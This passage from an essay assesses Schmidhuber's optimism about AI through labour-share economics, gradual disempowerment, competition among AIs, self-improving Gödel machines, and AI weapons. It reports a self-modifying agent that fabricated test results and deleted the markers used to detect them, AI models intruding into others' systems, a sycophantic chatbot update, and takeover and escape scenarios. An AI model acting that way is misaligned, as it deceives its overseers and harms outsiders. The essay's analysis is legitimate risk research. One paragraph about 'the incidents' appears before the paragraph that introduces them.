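Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, running deliveries and doing science, is essential for growth. If its supply stays fixed while the economy grows, its price rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay at the same level without limiting growth. His examples are crafts, literature, hospitality, and the work of judges and possibly academic economists. This division is similar to Schmidhuber's distinction between essential and luxury jobs. Restrepo concludes that machines will eventually take on all bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them, and that some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

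Wages need not fall to zero, because computing is never free. Suppose a computer would need 50 units of computing to do what a translator does in a day. Hiring her leaves those 50 units free for something else, so she is worth as much to an employer as they are. In Restrepo's model, a worker who competes with machines earns:

wage = *A* × *C*

Here *C* is the computing needed to replace the worker and *A* is the value of what one unit of computing can produce. People doing supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than this, because otherwise employers would automate the work. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin connect this with the comparison of humans to ants. Even ants might have something to trade with a being whose time is valuable.

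Labour's share of income is a different matter. Let *H* be the computing needed to replace all human work, and *Q* the computing that machines supply. Output is then *A* × (*H* + *Q*), of which workers receive *A* × *H*, so:

labour's share = *H* / (*H* + *Q*)

If *H* is 100 and each unit of computing produces one unit of output, the results are:

| Machine computing (*Q*) | Total output | Total wages | Labour's share |
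|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 99,900 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |

Labour's share of income is 1% when machines supply 99 times as much computing as human work is worth. Nobody's pay has fallen, but almost all the growth has gone to the owners of computers. If people keep some supplementary work to themselves, their share is even lower, because that work pays less than the formula assumes.

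Restrepo's figures give a rough idea of how far away this is. He estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. At the lower estimate, eight billion brains have 80,000 times the capacity of the computers, so computing capacity would have to grow about eight million-fold to bring labour's share down to 1%. If it grew tenfold every five years, the rate at which Schmidhuber says computing gets cheaper, this would take about 35 years, or about 45 at the higher estimate. But an AI may need far less computing than a brain to do the same job, and capacity can grow faster than prices fall, so the date could be much earlier.

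Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI, because otherwise some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. This argument holds if labour and computing are the only scarce resources. If land and energy are scarce too, people in the zone have to compete with AIs for them, and could end up like Yudkowsky's horses, whose work became worth less than their hay. Restrepo replies that people also own the land, so their wages and rents together would still rise. This is reassuring only for people who own land or live under a government that shares the rent.

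Individual workers could also do badly even if workers as a group did well. Automation comes gradually when computing is scarce, so people have time to change jobs. But if computing is plentiful and only the right program is missing, a trade's wages can drop as soon as someone writes a program for the last of its tasks that machines couldn't do.

Luxury jobs fare worse in Restrepo's model than in Schmidhuber's predictions. Restrepo assumes that enough computing can make up for a lack of human warmth, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist when a tireless team of artificial experts was available. Some people surely would. If fans want a singer because she is human, no amount of computing can replace her and Restrepo's cap on her wages doesn't apply, though the fans still need money to pay her.

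Restrepo ends with what he calls a question of meaning. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the world he describes, "we would not be missed". People would be economically irrelevant, but in his model they could still earn higher wages than they do now.

### Income, ownership and political power

A tiny labour share would not by itself make people poor or powerless. A retired teacher may earn no wages but live well on her investments. A citizen of a rich monarchy may receive free health care and a comfortable government salary but have no say in how the country is run, while a voter in a poor democracy may have a say but little money.

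People could therefore live as comfortably as Schmidhuber expects without earning much, if they owned computers or received payments from those who did. Restrepo mentions a universal income and treating computing as a public resource whose returns go to everyone. Either would depend on a government willing to maintain it. Private ownership depends on government too, because shares are worth something only while courts and police enforce the owner's rights. A worker who loses her savings can start again on her wages, but someone who loses the shares or state pension they live on has no wages to rebuild from.

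### Why institutions serve people

The best-known argument that governments would stop protecting people comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They point out that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also need human work and cooperation, so they would fail if they neglected people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence protects people more than most of us realize, since nobody has seen a society without it. AI could end this dependence even if no AI sought power or disobeyed its owner.

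People can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas produce it, and because they earn money by doing useful work. Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of American economic output. If AIs did the work, less money would go to people, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. Firms that kept humans in charge would lose business to firms that didn't. Once a skill looked likely to become obsolete, people would stop learning it and employers would stop teaching it, which would speed up the change.

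Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a kind of evolution in which beliefs and customs compete to spread. Harmful ones have always been limited by their need for living people to carry them, since a community that adopted a sufficiently destructive creed tended to collapse. AIs that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep such a creed going without its human followers. In a milder outcome, human culture could flourish but have little influence on anything outside itself, much like many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their peoples remain marginal in the states around them.

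States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that wanted productive workers and loyal armies had reason to build schools and extend rights, and even a dictator depends on guards, who might refuse to shoot. An AI-run economy would supply the taxes, and automated police and weapons would not refuse orders. Citizens might still vote, but politicians would increasingly rely on AIs to draft laws, explain them and carry them out.

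Oil-rich countries offer a partial test of whether people can live well without power, because their governments can fund themselves from oil instead of taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the units of text that AI systems process, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live fairly comfortably but have little say in government. These two countries are better evidence for comfort without power than for ruin. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it was a stable democracy before it found any and has remained one. That supports the paper's proposal to introduce such taxes early, while governments still need their citizens.

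People usually count on one institution to correct another, as when the state taxes companies that grow too rich. Kulveit and colleagues warn that these corrections can backfire. If the state supports everyone with money from AI companies, citizens depend on the state, which no longer depends on their taxes. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains control over what they read. Companies can also influence the institutions meant to correct them, as tobacco companies did when they spent decades using their wealth to shape laws and public attitudes. AI companies could use their profits to win looser rules and public approval, then earn still more.

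### How comfort could end in death

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain prosperous but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Higher prices could turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment, because AIs need land, energy and raw materials, and the companies that run them may be able to pay more for these than farmers or households can.

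Suppose people's incomes rise by 2% a year and the price of food by 5%. Each year they can afford about 3% less food, roughly the rate at which Kenya's wild animals declined. After 50 years, their income buys less than a quarter of the food it did at the start. Entertainment might be almost free by then, since it needs little except computing, so people could have plenty of it and still go hungry.

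Some goods might disappear. If humans made up a tiny part of the market, manufacturers could stop making fertilizer for food crops or spare parts for water pumps because AI customers paid more for other products. People couldn't force manufacturers to continue by going on strike if nobody needed human work. People would then die of hunger and untreated illness, even though no machine had attacked them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans would be unlikely to survive gradual disempowerment for long.

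But growth would also make people cheaper to keep alive. In an economy 10,000 times larger than today's, feeding everyone could cost a tiny fraction of output. People would starve only if no government, owner or AI with the means to feed them chose to do so. As with Earth's share of sunlight, very faint concern for people might be enough to sustain them. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect institutions to care less about people, but these don't show that the concern would disappear.

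### Whether people would let it happen

The critical essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* starts from the fact that people own the machines. AIs don't collect wages today, so their earnings go to human owners, who could have other AIs invest the money. If AIs started earning for themselves, governments could tax them at more than 50%. The essay therefore predicts that a small number of humans will become extremely powerful, not that everyone will lose power.

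The critic also doubts that AIs could quietly displace the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies. If developers had learned to make AIs reliably do what people intend, these people would have honest AI advisers to warn them. The critic guesses that all humans losing power despite this is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AIs with the wrong goals.

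This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it is little comfort to the rest of humanity. The ordinary people Schmidhuber pictures making videos and cooking for each other would be just as dependent on a few billionaires as on a few AIs. Legal ownership can also outlast real control. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. But English kings resisted losing their power. Parliament had to fight a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him, which suggests that today's rulers might also notice and resist.

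*How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses companies run by AIs on behalf of human owners, relies on politics, saying that humans will keep the power to vote for representatives and regulate AI. Even if elections continue, Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would listen as closely to voters whose taxes and labour they no longer needed.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people in this story hardly react to what is happening to them. He notes that Kulveit and colleagues include plenty of feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. He expects people to organize against AI, countries to adopt it at different speeds, and trends to stall or reverse. He also thinks the expectation of superintelligence alone could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives, just as rumours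 of a bank's collapse can bring it down.

Jedlička is right that a forecast covering decades needs to include politics, though Kulveit and colleagues explain that resistance might fail because a country that holds back risks falling behind its rivals. His objection also makes Schmidhuber's future seem less likely. If people fight over AI instead of drifting into dependence, they may keep more of their power, but they won't have a calm transition in which everyone goes on doing "the human thing". De Garis's war between Cosmists and Terrans is an extreme version of the upheaval Jedlička has in mind.

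People who give up power might be able to recover it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic way of getting it back. People often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules, and they can depend on a machine without losing control of it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats the slow pace of disempowerment as a reason for optimism, because people would have time to see the problems and use AI to help solve them.

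But recovery could become harder with time. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* describes Subramanyam Sahoo's 2026 argument that people hand over decisions because they are slower than AIs, then lose the ability to make those decisions themselves, and finally can't resist. A society of video-makers and coaches would be especially vulnerable. If no human had run a power grid for fifty years, voters could order the AIs to hand it back and find no one able to operate it. They could guard against this by training human operators and regularly having them run the grid, as airline pilots still practise flying by hand, but every exercise would cost money and look unnecessary until people needed those skills.

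*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* also questions how well institutions serve people. If institutions already serve many people badly, there may be less protection to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, but people may also be less able to correct mistakes in time.

### What labour's share shows so far

Labour's share of American income is now at a record low, which looks at first like the start of Restrepo's forecast. The share, as Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) explains, is the part of the country's income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, while the rest goes to profits, dividends, rents and interest. There are two common measures:

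| Measure | Latest level in these reports | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation as a share of output, nonfarm businesses | 52.8%, second quarter of 2026 | Lowest since the series began in 1947 |
| Pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, whole economy | 49.6%, third quarter of 2026 | 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 below half |

The first figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and the second from the Commerce Department, as reported in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). They cover different parts of the economy, so the three-point gap between them does not represent a fall over three months. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows that the first measure was 1.6% lower in the third quarter than a year earlier, a fall of a little under one percentage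 point in the share.

Labour's share of US income began to decline long before modern AI. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) traces the decline from about 58% in 1970 and links it to weaker unions, globalization, corporate mergers and tax policy. McGeever's *US workers’ share of GDP at an all-time low* (2026) reports that productivity rose by more than 90% between 1980 and 2025, while hourly pay rose by 33%. Kulveit and colleagues therefore overlook a substantial fall in recent decades when they state that labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century.

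AI may not have contributed much to the latest productivity gains either. In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), the economist Gregory Daco attributes them mostly to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment. But he expects technological booms to concentrate income in a few large firms at first, and he thinks labour's share of income could fall below 50%. AI could also lower that share without replacing anyone, because companies that sell chips and data centres make large profits during an investment boom.

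Restrepo's formula applies only once computers can do everything, so putting 49.6% into it doesn't show that machines already do half of all work. Most of the income that doesn't go to workers goes to the owners of things like buildings, land and ordinary machinery. People are also not leaving work in large numbers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that hours worked in nonfarm businesses rose by 0.2% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Hourly pay fell by 0.1% after inflation over the same year, but one year's change of that size is far too small to confirm or refute any of these forecasts.

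Better evidence would separate the effects of AI from those of other causes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AIs' share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions made by AIs and how much money AIs spend without supervision. Even these measures would reveal little about political power, which does not necessarily fall when wages do. For example, American voters gave the Democrats control of Congress in November 2026, when labour's share was at or near its lowest on record.

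## The outcome in which AIs with different goals compete

Schmidhuber does not expect AIs to act as one group. In 2017 he predicted trillions of different types of AI, in a fast-changing ecology that humans could not follow. When Kantrowitz read him this prediction nine years later, in the interview that StationLM transcribes, Schmidhuber did not retract it. If he is right, people who wanted to recover their power would face many AIs with different goals.

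In the *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber predicted that users will plug different, conflicting goals into a published recipe for AI, so attempts to allow only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed". He said the laws of physics and the supply of resources will determine which goals help their AIs multiply and dominate the rest, and that "only survivors promote their values".

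Of Schmidhuber's statements, this is the hardest to reconcile with his calm about extinction. Elsewhere he says that people will be safe because AIs will have moved away, lost interest or become curious. In this outcome, competition favours AIs with whatever traits help them multiply. Keeping humans alive helps an AI do that while humans run the power stations, buy the products and own the data centres, but he forecasts that machines will eventually be able to do all of this without them.

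### How a Gödel machine keeps its goal

The self-improving AI he had in mind was the Gödel machine, which he named after the logician Kurt Gödel. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with some ordinary method for acting in the world, a program that searches for proofs, and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's own code, what its designer knows about the surroundings, and the goal. The goal takes the form of a utility function, a formula that gives every possible future a score. A typical one adds up the rewards the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

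utility = expected value of (reward now + reward at the next step + … + reward at the last step)

The designer decides what earns a reward. In one of the paper's examples, the total reward goes up by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.

The searcher tries one proof-writing program after another, looking for a proof that switching to some new code immediately will bring higher utility than keeping the old code. When it finds such a proof, the machine makes the switch, and the new code may include a better searcher. Keeping the old code would let the machine continue searching for something better, so the proof has to show that waiting is not worthwhile. This prevents the machine from making a small improvement that would block a larger one.

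Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. The machine therefore has to skip some improvements that would work, along with any whose proofs need more time or memory than it has.

Nothing in this process checks whether the goal is good. A user can supply a formula that rewards curing malaria or one that rewards sinking ships, and the machine will improve itself equally well for either. It also evaluates every rewrite by its current goal, so a machine with the goal of curing malaria would normally reject a rewrite that changed that goal. Nobody knows how to write friendliness towards humans as a formula, but if someone could, a Gödel machine would be a promising way to preserve it.

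Schmidhuber was pessimistic about ensuring that all AIs would be friendly. He said that nobody could stop some people from building unfriendly ones, which would then compete with the friendly ones. He did not say that friendly AIs were impossible, and most AIs might be friendly at first.

Nobody has built a Gödel machine capable of anything impressive. In *Philosophers & futurists, catch up* (2012), a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, Schmidhuber complained that self-improving AI was already far more advanced than many philosophers and futurists realized. But the results he was proudest of were theoretical. They guaranteed a problem solver that was nearly optimal except for a fixed delay, and a reader of the *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* pointed out that a fixed delay can be impractically long.

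Programmers have since made progress by giving up on proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana AI and researchers at the University of British Columbia presented in 2025, changes its own code, tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps a collection of versions to build on. Its score on a standard set of software repairs rose from 20% to 50%. But it also made up results for tests it had not run. When the researchers rewarded it for stopping, one version got a high score by removing the markers they used to detect made-up results, because selection favoured high scores rather than the behaviour the researchers wanted.

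### What competition rewards

A small model shows how harshly competition would treat an AI that looked after people. Suppose two AIs start at the same size and reinvest what they produce. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a share *c* of its output on keeping humans alive. By the time the first has grown by a factor of *F*, the second is smaller by this ratio:

size of caring AI / size of ruthless AI = 1 / *F*ᶜ

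Schmidhuber told Jazzyear that self-replicating machines would make the solar system's economy billions of times larger than today's, so the last column of the table roughly matches his forecast.

| Share spent on humans | Caring AI's relative size after 1,000-fold growth | After million-fold growth | After billion-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 1% | 93% | 87% | 81% |
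| 10% | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.003% |

An AI that spends a thousandth of its output on people hardly falls behind, even after growing a billion-fold, while one that spends half ends up with a negligible share of the resources. So selection need not eliminate concern for humans if acting on it takes only a small share of an AI's output, as it would for AIs that already had most of the Sun's energy. It would take a large share early on, when the land and power that people need are a large part of what any AI could get. The model also leaves out fighting, in which an AI with an eighth of its rival's resources might lose.

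A patient AI could avoid most of the penalty. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, discussed a similar idea in a 2019 essay, *The strategy-stealing assumption*, in which an AI can copy whatever its rivals do to gain influence and later use that influence for its own goals. An AI that cared about people could expand as ruthlessly as the others and use what it gained for human welfare once the competition was over. But people would need food in the meantime, so the AI would have to keep providing for them, or else save something like their genetic records and hope to bring humanity back.

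Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, developed the evolutionary argument at length in a 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Natural selection can occur without genes, as long as individuals differ, pass on their traits, and leave more or fewer successors because of those traits. Hendrycks argues that AIs meet all three conditions. Companies build many kinds, base new models on successful old ones, and make more copies of those that do well. He expects firms and armies to favour AIs that take over human work, and each to be under pressure to supervise them less than its rivals do. Deception and a desire for power could spread too if they helped AIs stay in use.

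Biologists can explain why selfish competition sometimes produces kindness, but Hendrycks doubts that the same mechanisms will help people much. Animals help relatives, and an AI's closest relatives are other AIs. Animals also help those who can return the favour, which humans may be unable to do for AIs. He proposes changing what competition selects for by designing AIs' motives carefully, restricting what AIs can do and building institutions that reward cooperation.

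The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in 2024, in *The selfish machine?*, that AI development looks more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild. Breeders choose which animals reproduce, and they have usually chosen tame ones. If customers and engineers choose AIs for obedience, even a ruthless market might produce obedient AIs. This is a good objection to the idea that competition always favours selfishness. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs could be very dangerous if they went feral, reproducing without human supervision. Schmidhuber expects AIs to reproduce this way, through robot factories that copy themselves far from Earth.

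Schmidhuber's own advice sounds rather like Boudry and Friederich's. When Jazzyear put it to him that very capable AI left no room for trial and error, he said this was like refusing to have children because one of them might become a serial killer. He said people should educate AIs to be friendly, rational and responsible, as they do babies, and that this would greatly improve the odds. It probably would for AIs whose owners took the trouble, but by his 2011 argument some owners won't, and the long-run outcome depends on which AIs multiply. And unlike a serial killer, who is one person among billions of roughly equal ability, a badly educated superintelligence could copy itself.

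### Whether rivals would protect a third party

In his 2025 interview with Scarfe, Schmidhuber called the idea of a single all-powerful superintelligence unrealistic, according to *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs*. getAbstract summarizes his alternative as many AIs that compete and collaborate within rapidly changing niches. He offered this as a forecast and does not seem to have said outright that the AIs would keep people safe by holding one another in check. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, does draw that conclusion and expects good AIs to stop bad ones.

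Schmidhuber's forecast of many AIs is hard to reconcile with his belief in 2011 that a roughly human-level AI could become vastly superhuman within hours or days. One reader of the *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* saw a contradiction, because the first such AI could take over before it had any rivals. Another replied that the world is big and that an AI without physical machinery might run into practical difficulties.

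The outcome depends heavily on how fast AIs grow in power. Suppose one AI has a three-month lead over its rival. If AIs double their power every week, the leader will be about 8,000 times as powerful, and nobody will be able to check it, but if they double it every year, the leader will be only 19% ahead. Schmidhuber now stresses how slowly robots improve, which makes a world of many AIs more likely than his 2011 answer implied.

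Having many AIs could make people much safer or much less safe. If a single AI ruled and had a 90% chance of being willing to leave humans alone, humanity's chance of survival would be 90%. If there were ten equally powerful AIs, each with that same 90% chance, and one friendly AI were enough to protect everybody, the chance of survival would be almost 100%. But if one unfriendly AI were enough to kill everybody, people would survive only if all ten were friendly, and the chance would be 35%. LeCun's conclusion therefore depends on defence being easier than attack. These figures also assume that the ten AIs are independent, but AIs that learned from the same data by the same methods might share the same faults.

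A friendly AI would protect people because it cared about them. It is harder to see why AIs would protect people if they didn't care about them and were restrained only by each other. A balance of power gives each AI a reason to fear the others, but not necessarily a reason to protect anyone else.

History has examples of both outcomes for weak countries between strong ones. In 1839 the European powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, largely because none of them wanted another to control it, and the arrangement lasted until Germany invaded in 1914. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves in three stages between 1772 and 1795, in shares meant to keep any of them from gaining too much on the others. Poland did not regain its independence until 1918.

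Rivals are more likely to leave a third party alone when they can't agree on how to divide what it has. AIs might be unusually good at agreeing, because they could inspect one another's code, work out each side's chances in a war and write self-enforcing contracts. This would help AIs keep the peace with one another, but it would also help them divide up Earth. Belgium also had an army and could choose its allies, and humans could use the same tactics only while their help was worth having.

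Schmidhuber has explained how selfish machines can learn to be kind. In an interview that StationLM transcribed, he told Kantrowitz that when robots face tasks none of them can do alone, each gains by helping the others, and even by caring for one that is sick. He called altruism "just a natural consequence of the egoism" of such agents, and said people might call the extreme form love. The explanation is sound, and it makes cooperation among AIs quite likely. But the robots care for a sick partner because they will need its help again. AIs that could do everything without humans would not have that reason to look after people.

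Reputation might still protect people a little. An AI that expects to meet a stronger one has reason to support a general rule against harming the weak, and it could show its support by treating humans well. This works only if the other AIs care how it treats humans and it has no easier way to prove its good faith. AIs could also agree to respect each other's property without including humans, just as European powers made treaties with one another while seizing land in Africa.

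### What companies have to sell

Schmidhuber's commercial argument is a better answer to the problem of selection, because it has people do some of the selecting. In his BBVA talk, he said that the big AI companies want to sell things and that people buy only what they think is good for them. Companies therefore compete to make AIs that customers will like. He called this "a simple commercial bias" towards good AI, and it is his main reason for estimating that 95% of AI research is benign. As long as this bias lasts, an AI multiplies by pleasing humans, so keeping them alive and content helps it compete.

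He had made the same case in June 2023 on Scarfe's podcast, Machine Learning Street Talk. He said that AI development cannot be stopped but can be channelled for humankind's good, and he suspected that some signatories of the open letters were seeking attention. He also supported research on giving AIs acceptable goals, though he expected it to have limits. The podcast quotes him as conceding that "there is no proof that we will be safe forever", so even in the year of the Guardian interview he did not think that the market guaranteed safety.

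The commercial bias favours what customers think is good for them, and they may be wrong. It also gives no weight to people who are neither buyer nor seller, unless laws or lawsuits make the seller pay for harming them. Buyers can reward only the qualities they can observe. They notice at once if an AI writes bad code, but they cannot tell how it would behave if it were powerful enough to ignore them.

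The same commercial pressure also pushes AI development away from serving human customers. Schmidhuber told Jazzyear that there will be "enormous commercial pressure" to create machines that copy themselves, because the machines' owners will become very rich. He expects these machines to spread beyond human reach. On a different subject in the same interview, he said that corporations have to maximize shareholder value while scientists look for discoveries, and that nobody should expect the two aims to be aligned. Maximizing shareholder value might also conflict with human survival.

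### What the market has delivered so far

Commercial AI has had public failures that test different parts of the argument. Character.AI, which offers conversations with artificial companions, is the clearest test of whether people buy only what is good for them. Its users liked the product, and investors valued the company at about a billion dollars in 2023. But parents sued it over the deaths of users who were minors, and in November 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended chats.

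These lawsuits do not establish that the chatbot caused the deaths, but they do give good reason to doubt that a product must be good for people because they choose to use it. The company did change its product, as Schmidhuber could point out, but much of the pressure to do so came from lawsuits and public officials after the deaths. That kind of correction requires survivors who can sue and a defendant who has to obey the judge.

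Seeking customers' approval can also make an AI behave worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the chatbot had begun to flatter people and agree with them too readily. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. OpenAI had also begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

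The incidents are evidence that a company with strong commercial reasons to avoid embarrassment can still produce AIs that harm outsiders in pursuit of a task. They are not evidence of AIs with hostile aims, because human error made the break-ins possible and the models were trying to do what their testers had asked. Customers who buy an AI to work unsupervised are paying partly for its persistence, so the market may be encouraging the trait that caused the trouble, although the incidents alone cannot establish that.

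In August 2026, Deutschlandfunk reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had intruded into other organisations' systems, even though both companies had strong commercial reasons to avoid such an embarrassment. This suggests that a company's wish to please its customers is not enough to protect people who aren't customers. The intrusions are not evidence of AIs with hostile aims, and both companies disclosed what had happened.

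OpenAI could withdraw a faulty update because it controlled the computers that ran it. Nobody could do the same with robot factories that copied themselves in space, so the commercial bias is weakest for the AIs that matter most in Schmidhuber's forecast.

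## The outcome in which humans harm each other with AI weapons

Armies and criminals also buy AI, and some want to use it to hurt people. Schmidhuber readily concedes this danger, but he considers it far smaller than that of the hydrogen bomb.

He made the comparison in May 2023, when the German newspaper F.A.Z. asked him whether the one-sentence statement on extinction was justified. In *Verglichen mit der Wasserstoffbombe ist KI mehr als harmlos*, he replied that people should be much more afraid of hydrogen bombs, because enough of them remain, despite disarmament, to wipe out human civilization within two hours without any AI. He called today's AI "more than harmless" in comparison.

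Schmidhuber does not expect people to cooperate well enough to prevent misuse of AI, and he usually cites the war in Ukraine as an example. In 2018, according to Digi24's *Polemica privind apariția unui „dictator nemuritor”*, he said the only valid worry about AI was that it might become too much like humans, because extreme competition between people is one step away from war.

### What a nuclear war would do

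In 2022, the journal *Nature Food* published the best-known estimate of deaths from a nuclear war, by Xia and colleagues. Burning cities, factories and oilfields would send smoke into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of extinction risks, Xia and colleagues estimated that over 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion (about 60% of everyone alive) after one between Russia and the United States.

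Schmidhuber is therefore right that these weapons could destroy most of civilization, though it would take longer than two hours. Most of the victims would starve over the following months and years, many of them in countries that no bomb hit.

The estimates are uncertain. Reisner and colleagues, a rival team, expect the fires to produce less soot and spread it less widely, which would mean fewer deaths. But *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* points out that Xia and colleagues' model leaves out the damage that extra ultraviolet light could do to crops after a nuclear war.

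Even so, nuclear war appears unlikely to cause extinction directly, according to *Extinction of the human species*. Pointing to the hydrogen bomb, as Schmidhuber does, is a good answer to someone worried about mass death in the next few years, but a weaker answer to the statement the newspaper asked him about, which concerned extinction. The statement's signatories also agreed with him that nuclear war deserves urgent attention, since they named it as a priority alongside AI.

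### How AI weapons stand in 2026

According to *AI-controlled weapons are here and scary* (Dahm, 2026), drones have caused 75% to 95% of the damage on the ground in Ukraine since 2024. These drones generally need human pilots to steer them, so AI isn't responsible for most of that damage. But electronic jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone, and both armies want software that can finish the flight without it. The American company Shield AI is working with Ukraine on a system that would let drones in a swarm change course, divide targets among themselves and attack despite jamming.

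A Ukrainian soldier told the BBC that the army's ground robots can move and detect the enemy on their own, but that a human still decides when to fire. That rule will be hard to keep under jamming, because a pilot who has lost contact with a drone can't authorize it to attack. An army may have to choose between letting the drone attack on its own and losing it, even if nobody wanted autonomous weapons.

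None of this contradicts Schmidhuber's ranking. Dahm puts Ukraine's drone production by 2025 at around five million. If every one of those drones killed one person, the total would be a thousandth of Xia and colleagues' figure for a nuclear war between Russia and the United States. However, a weapon's danger also depends on how likely people are to use it, and armies use drones every day, while no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

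AI can also do harm by helping to choose what to attack. The American armed forces used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. It helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and the cause is still in dispute. Newsweek describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

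Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

A human decision is a safeguard only if the person has the time and information to disagree. The reviewers may have had enough time, since seven people who each checked a target every ten minutes could get through a thousand in a day. But if they checked each target against the same old records the software had used, they would approve its mistakes. If outdated intelligence did cause the Minab strike, people could have made that error without AI, but AI would still have made it easier to repeat such errors a thousand times a day.

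### Whether AI could make nuclear war more likely

Schmidhuber often adds that hydrogen bombs can destroy cities "without any AI". He is right, but here he treats AI and nuclear weapons as separate dangers when one could make the other worse.

In 2018 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held workshops with experts on nuclear security and AI on how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. Digi24 reports that the experts mainly feared a malfunction or deliberate act involving AI in the systems that control missiles. They also worried that AI could undermine deterrence. A country is less likely to attack if its enemy could still strike back, which is why nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines and on trucks. If AI made those missiles easy to find, a government that feared losing them might fire them first.

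AI could also leave leaders less time to think. Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, said that the speed of AI "will make it problematical in crisis situations" (Fortune, 2023). In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the warning and reported it as a false alarm. An AI might have been better than the old system at recognizing the error, but a system that responded to the warning within seconds would have left nobody time to doubt it.

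Governments have so far left the final decision to people. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not prevent AI from shaping the information a president sees before deciding.

One result suggests that this influence could be dangerous. According to Dahm, AI resorted to nuclear strikes 95% of the time in simulated war games. This alarming figure is a good reason not to rely on such models for advice about escalation, but it does not predict what would happen in a real crisis or show how likely war is. Nobody dies in a game, and a model may choose a nuclear strike because games and stories about nuclear crises so often include one.

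Even a modest effect of AI on the probability of nuclear war would matter. For example, if AI raised the annual chance from 0.5% to 0.75%, the total risk over 50 years would rise from 22% to 31%. A ranking like Schmidhuber's would attribute all the deaths in the extra wars to nuclear weapons and none to AI.

### What the 5% and 95% figures show

Schmidhuber also plays down AI weapons by saying that little AI research goes into them. Fox News reported that he told the Guardian in 2023 that "in 95% of all cases" AI research is about making human lives longer, healthier and easier. At the BBVA event, he assigned the other 5% to improving weapons. He gave no source on either occasion, and the round numbers sound like a guess.

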